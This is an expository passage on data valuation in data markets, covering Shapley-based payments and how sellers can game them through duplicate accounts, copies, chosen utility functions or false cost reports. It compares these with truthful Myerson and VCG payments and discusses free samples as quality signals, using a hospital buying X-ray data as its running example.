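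*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the rule that identical data must get identical pay. Its Asymmetric Data Shapley averages contributions only over orders in which originals join before copies and synthetic variants. An exact copy then earns nothing because it adds nothing, while a useful variant earns what it adds to the originals. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the exact scores take about $N \log N$ steps per query to compute. The market has to know which version is the original, though, and a thief who uploads first could be mistaken for the source.

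### Several accounts for one seller

A seller can also raise its total score by splitting its data between accounts, without copying anything. Suppose a model has a value of 1 if it has the data of both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Each seller then has a seller-level Shapley value of 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, and A's total rises to 2/3.

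Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that if $n$ sellers are all essential and one splits into $k$ accounts, its payment is multiplied by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With twelve sellers and three accounts, this is 36/14, or about 2.6. Provably, no rule can both pay each account its exact Shapley value and stop sellers from gaining by opening extra accounts.

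Adding up point values, as Lee and colleagues recommend, avoids the conflict because the result doesn't depend on how a seller's data is divided into accounts. If the model needs three images and A holds two of them, A gets 2/3 whether it uses one account or two. Lee and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on 30 logo images from each of four brands. They split Google's images into accounts of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. With seller-level values, both brands then received more credit than Vodafone for generated Vodafone logos, while the summed point values stayed stable. But the sum rewards copying, and Lee and colleagues say that defending against both account splitting and copying remains an open problem.

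To counter copying, Burnat and Davidson group near-identical examples into clusters, reduce the copies in each cluster, and value clusters instead of accounts. They tested this on eight simulated sellers with 60 examples each. The table shows the cheating seller's payment as a multiple of what it would receive if it were honest.

| Attack | Ordinary Shapley | Clusters of near-identical examples |
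|---|---|---|
| Split into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Near-copies spread over three accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the gain from near-copies but not the gain from plain splitting, because the split accounts had no similar examples to link them. Only outside evidence of ownership, such as identity checks, would help against splitting. The hospital should find this evidence easier to get than an anonymous online market would, because its sellers are medical institutions.

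The cut-off for "near-identical" needs tuning. At a loose cosine similarity of 0.85, clustering merged the data of unrelated sellers, and the gain from plain splitting rose to 1.84, worse than with no defence. Cut-offs of 0.90 and above worked for CIFAR-10 photographs, but news text needed 0.90 or below because higher cut-offs missed near-copies. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the hospital would probably need a strict cut-off to avoid merging different patients.

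### Choosing the utility function to suit a seller

Whoever computes the scores can also manipulate them. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue that many utility functions are equally defensible but lead to very different values. A dishonest marketplace could try several and keep the one that favours a preferred seller, and even an honest marketplace would have no principled way to choose.

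For example, suppose a model that predicts bone age has a typical error of 10 months with no purchased data, 5 with only A's data, 10 with only B's and 1 with both. If the utility is the fall in typical error, B's Shapley value is 2 out of a total of 9, or 22%. If it is the fall in squared error, which ranks the models in the same order, B gets 12 out of 99, or 12%.

Using a real credit dataset, Diehl and Wilson varied the minimum number of records a group needed to count as large enough to train a model, up to a tenth of the data. For the median record, the highest and lowest payments differed by about five times the average payment. OpenDataVal, the package used in the medical-image benchmark, ignores groups of fewer than five records by default. Across Diehl and Wilson's datasets, between 2% and 5% of records moved in or out of the lowest-scoring tenth depending on the utility.

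Banzhaf rankings changed little when the treatment of small groups changed, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when the performance measure changed. Leave-one-out rankings stay the same under any increasing transformation of that measure, but the method has the problems with overlap described earlier.

Their analysis of gaming leaves out KNN Shapley because it has an exact formula, but KNN Shapley has the same ambiguity. In the worked example, one image's score went from zero to negative when Wang and Jia changed how small groups are treated.

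No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. Diehl and Wilson suggest that searching for a favourable utility could also test how fragile a valuation is, and they mention outside rules or agreed procedures for choosing the utility. A marketplace could publish its utility function before anyone submits data, which would at least prevent it from choosing one after seeing who benefits. The hospital has less to fear when it computes the ranking itself, but it should still check whether its top sellers stay on top under a second reasonable utility.

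### Why paying the Shapley value invites false costs

Sellers have costs too, such as removing patients' names from records or accepting some privacy risk, and often only they know how high these are. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that paying sellers their Shapley or leave-one-out values gives them a reason to lie about these costs.

Suppose the hospital needs one collection, which is worth $100,000 to it. Supplying one would cost seller A $40,000 and seller B $60,000. Their collections are interchangeable, so the hospital uses the one with the lower reported cost. Each seller's Shapley value is $50,000, and under this rule the hospital pays both. The table shows A's profit, in thousands of dollars, if it reports its true cost and if it claims a cost of $70,000.

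| Payment rule | A reports 40 | A reports 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 − 40 = −40 | 0 |
| Myerson or VCG | 60 − 40 = 20 | 0 |

With Shapley payments, A does best by overstating its cost. The hospital then uses B's collection, and A still gets its $50,000 without supplying anything. Providing the data costs $20,000 more than necessary. Paying only the chosen seller would not fix this. If A's true cost were $55,000, it would lose $5,000 by winning, so it would still want to overstate its cost.

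In larger markets, a seller can supply less data by overstating its cost, while other sellers make up the difference. The buyer's model gets only slightly worse, so the seller's payment may fall by less than its costs do. Fan and colleagues simulated a market with one buyer and three sellers, in which one seller had a true cost of 5. That seller profited most by reporting a cost of 8 under Shapley payments and 9 under leave-one-out payments.

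The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule pays a seller for its effect on everybody else. With A present, the hospital gets data worth 100 and B has no costs, so the others gain a total of 100. Without A, the hospital still gets 100 but B bears a cost of 60, leaving 40. A's payment is the difference, 60. A's report affects whether it sells but not the price, so it gains nothing by lying.

The economist Roger Myerson's rule reaches the payment from the seller's reported cost $\hat{c}_j$:

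$$P_j = \hat{c}_j f_j(\hat{c}_j) + \int_{\hat{c}_j}^{\infty} f_j(u)\,du$$

Here $f_j(u)$ is the amount that seller $j$ would supply if it reported a cost of $u$. In the example, A supplies one collection if it reports a cost of 60 or less, and nothing otherwise. Its payment is 40 plus the remaining 20, which is again 60.

Fan and colleagues prove that Myerson's payment is the smallest that keeps sellers truthful and ensures that none of them loses money. They also prove that it equals the VCG payment if the purchase maximises total welfare and the buyer can choose any amounts. Myerson's payment works with any purchasing rule under which a seller never supplies more by reporting a higher cost, while VCG requires the purchase that maximises welfare. VCG is easier to compute because it takes one extra calculation without the seller, whereas Myerson's payment requires the outcome at every higher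 cost the seller could report.

A's price of $60,000 comes from B's cost, which no valuation score includes, so two datasets with the same score can deserve different prices. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, the 2025 workshop version of the work, applies the same payment rules to authors whose writing a language model looks up to answer questions.

These rules assume that everybody knows what the data is worth to the buyer. If the hospital can lie about that too, the VCG rule may need a subsidy. With A as the only seller, the hospital would pay A's cost of 40 and A would receive the hospital's value of 100, so someone else would have to provide the other 60. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee together truthful reports, voluntary participation, no subsidy and the best possible trade.

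### Free samples as signals of quality

Sellers also know more than buyers about the quality of their data, and free samples are one way to show that quality. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models when sellers would offer them. Each seller's data is either precise or noisy. Before a buyer arrives, and before knowing how good its data will be for that buyer, each seller commits to giving a number of free samples, up to a maximum. The buyer estimates each seller's noise from how much its samples vary, then runs an auction.

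In a nearly optimal auction, the buyer buys only from the seller with the lowest product of expected variance and "virtual cost". Virtual cost is the reported cost plus an allowance for the extra profit a seller can make because only it knows its true cost. A seller with an expected variance of 4 and a virtual cost of 3 scores 12, so it loses to one with a variance of 2 and a virtual cost of 5, which scores 10.

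Free samples can hurt even a seller with precise data, because a buyer who trusts the data needs less of it. In this model, cutting the expected variance from 4 to 1 halves the number of samples the buyer purchases at a given virtual cost. A seller whose data turns out noisy is less likely to win. For any number of sellers, there are settings where these risks are large enough that all of them may withhold free samples.

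But for any fixed level of quality and cost, once there are enough sellers, the only equilibrium is for all of them to offer the maximum number of samples. With many rivals, some competitor will probably look both precise and cheap, so a seller who holds back is unlikely to win. In some simulations, all sellers offered some samples but fewer than the maximum. The hospital can't assume that twelve sellers are enough, so it may have to require a sample from every bidder.

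The model assumes that sellers can't pick their best examples and that the buyer uses the samples only for evaluation. A real seller could choose its 100 clearest X-rays. The hospital can reduce this risk by asking the seller for a numbered list of records and choosing a random sample from it.
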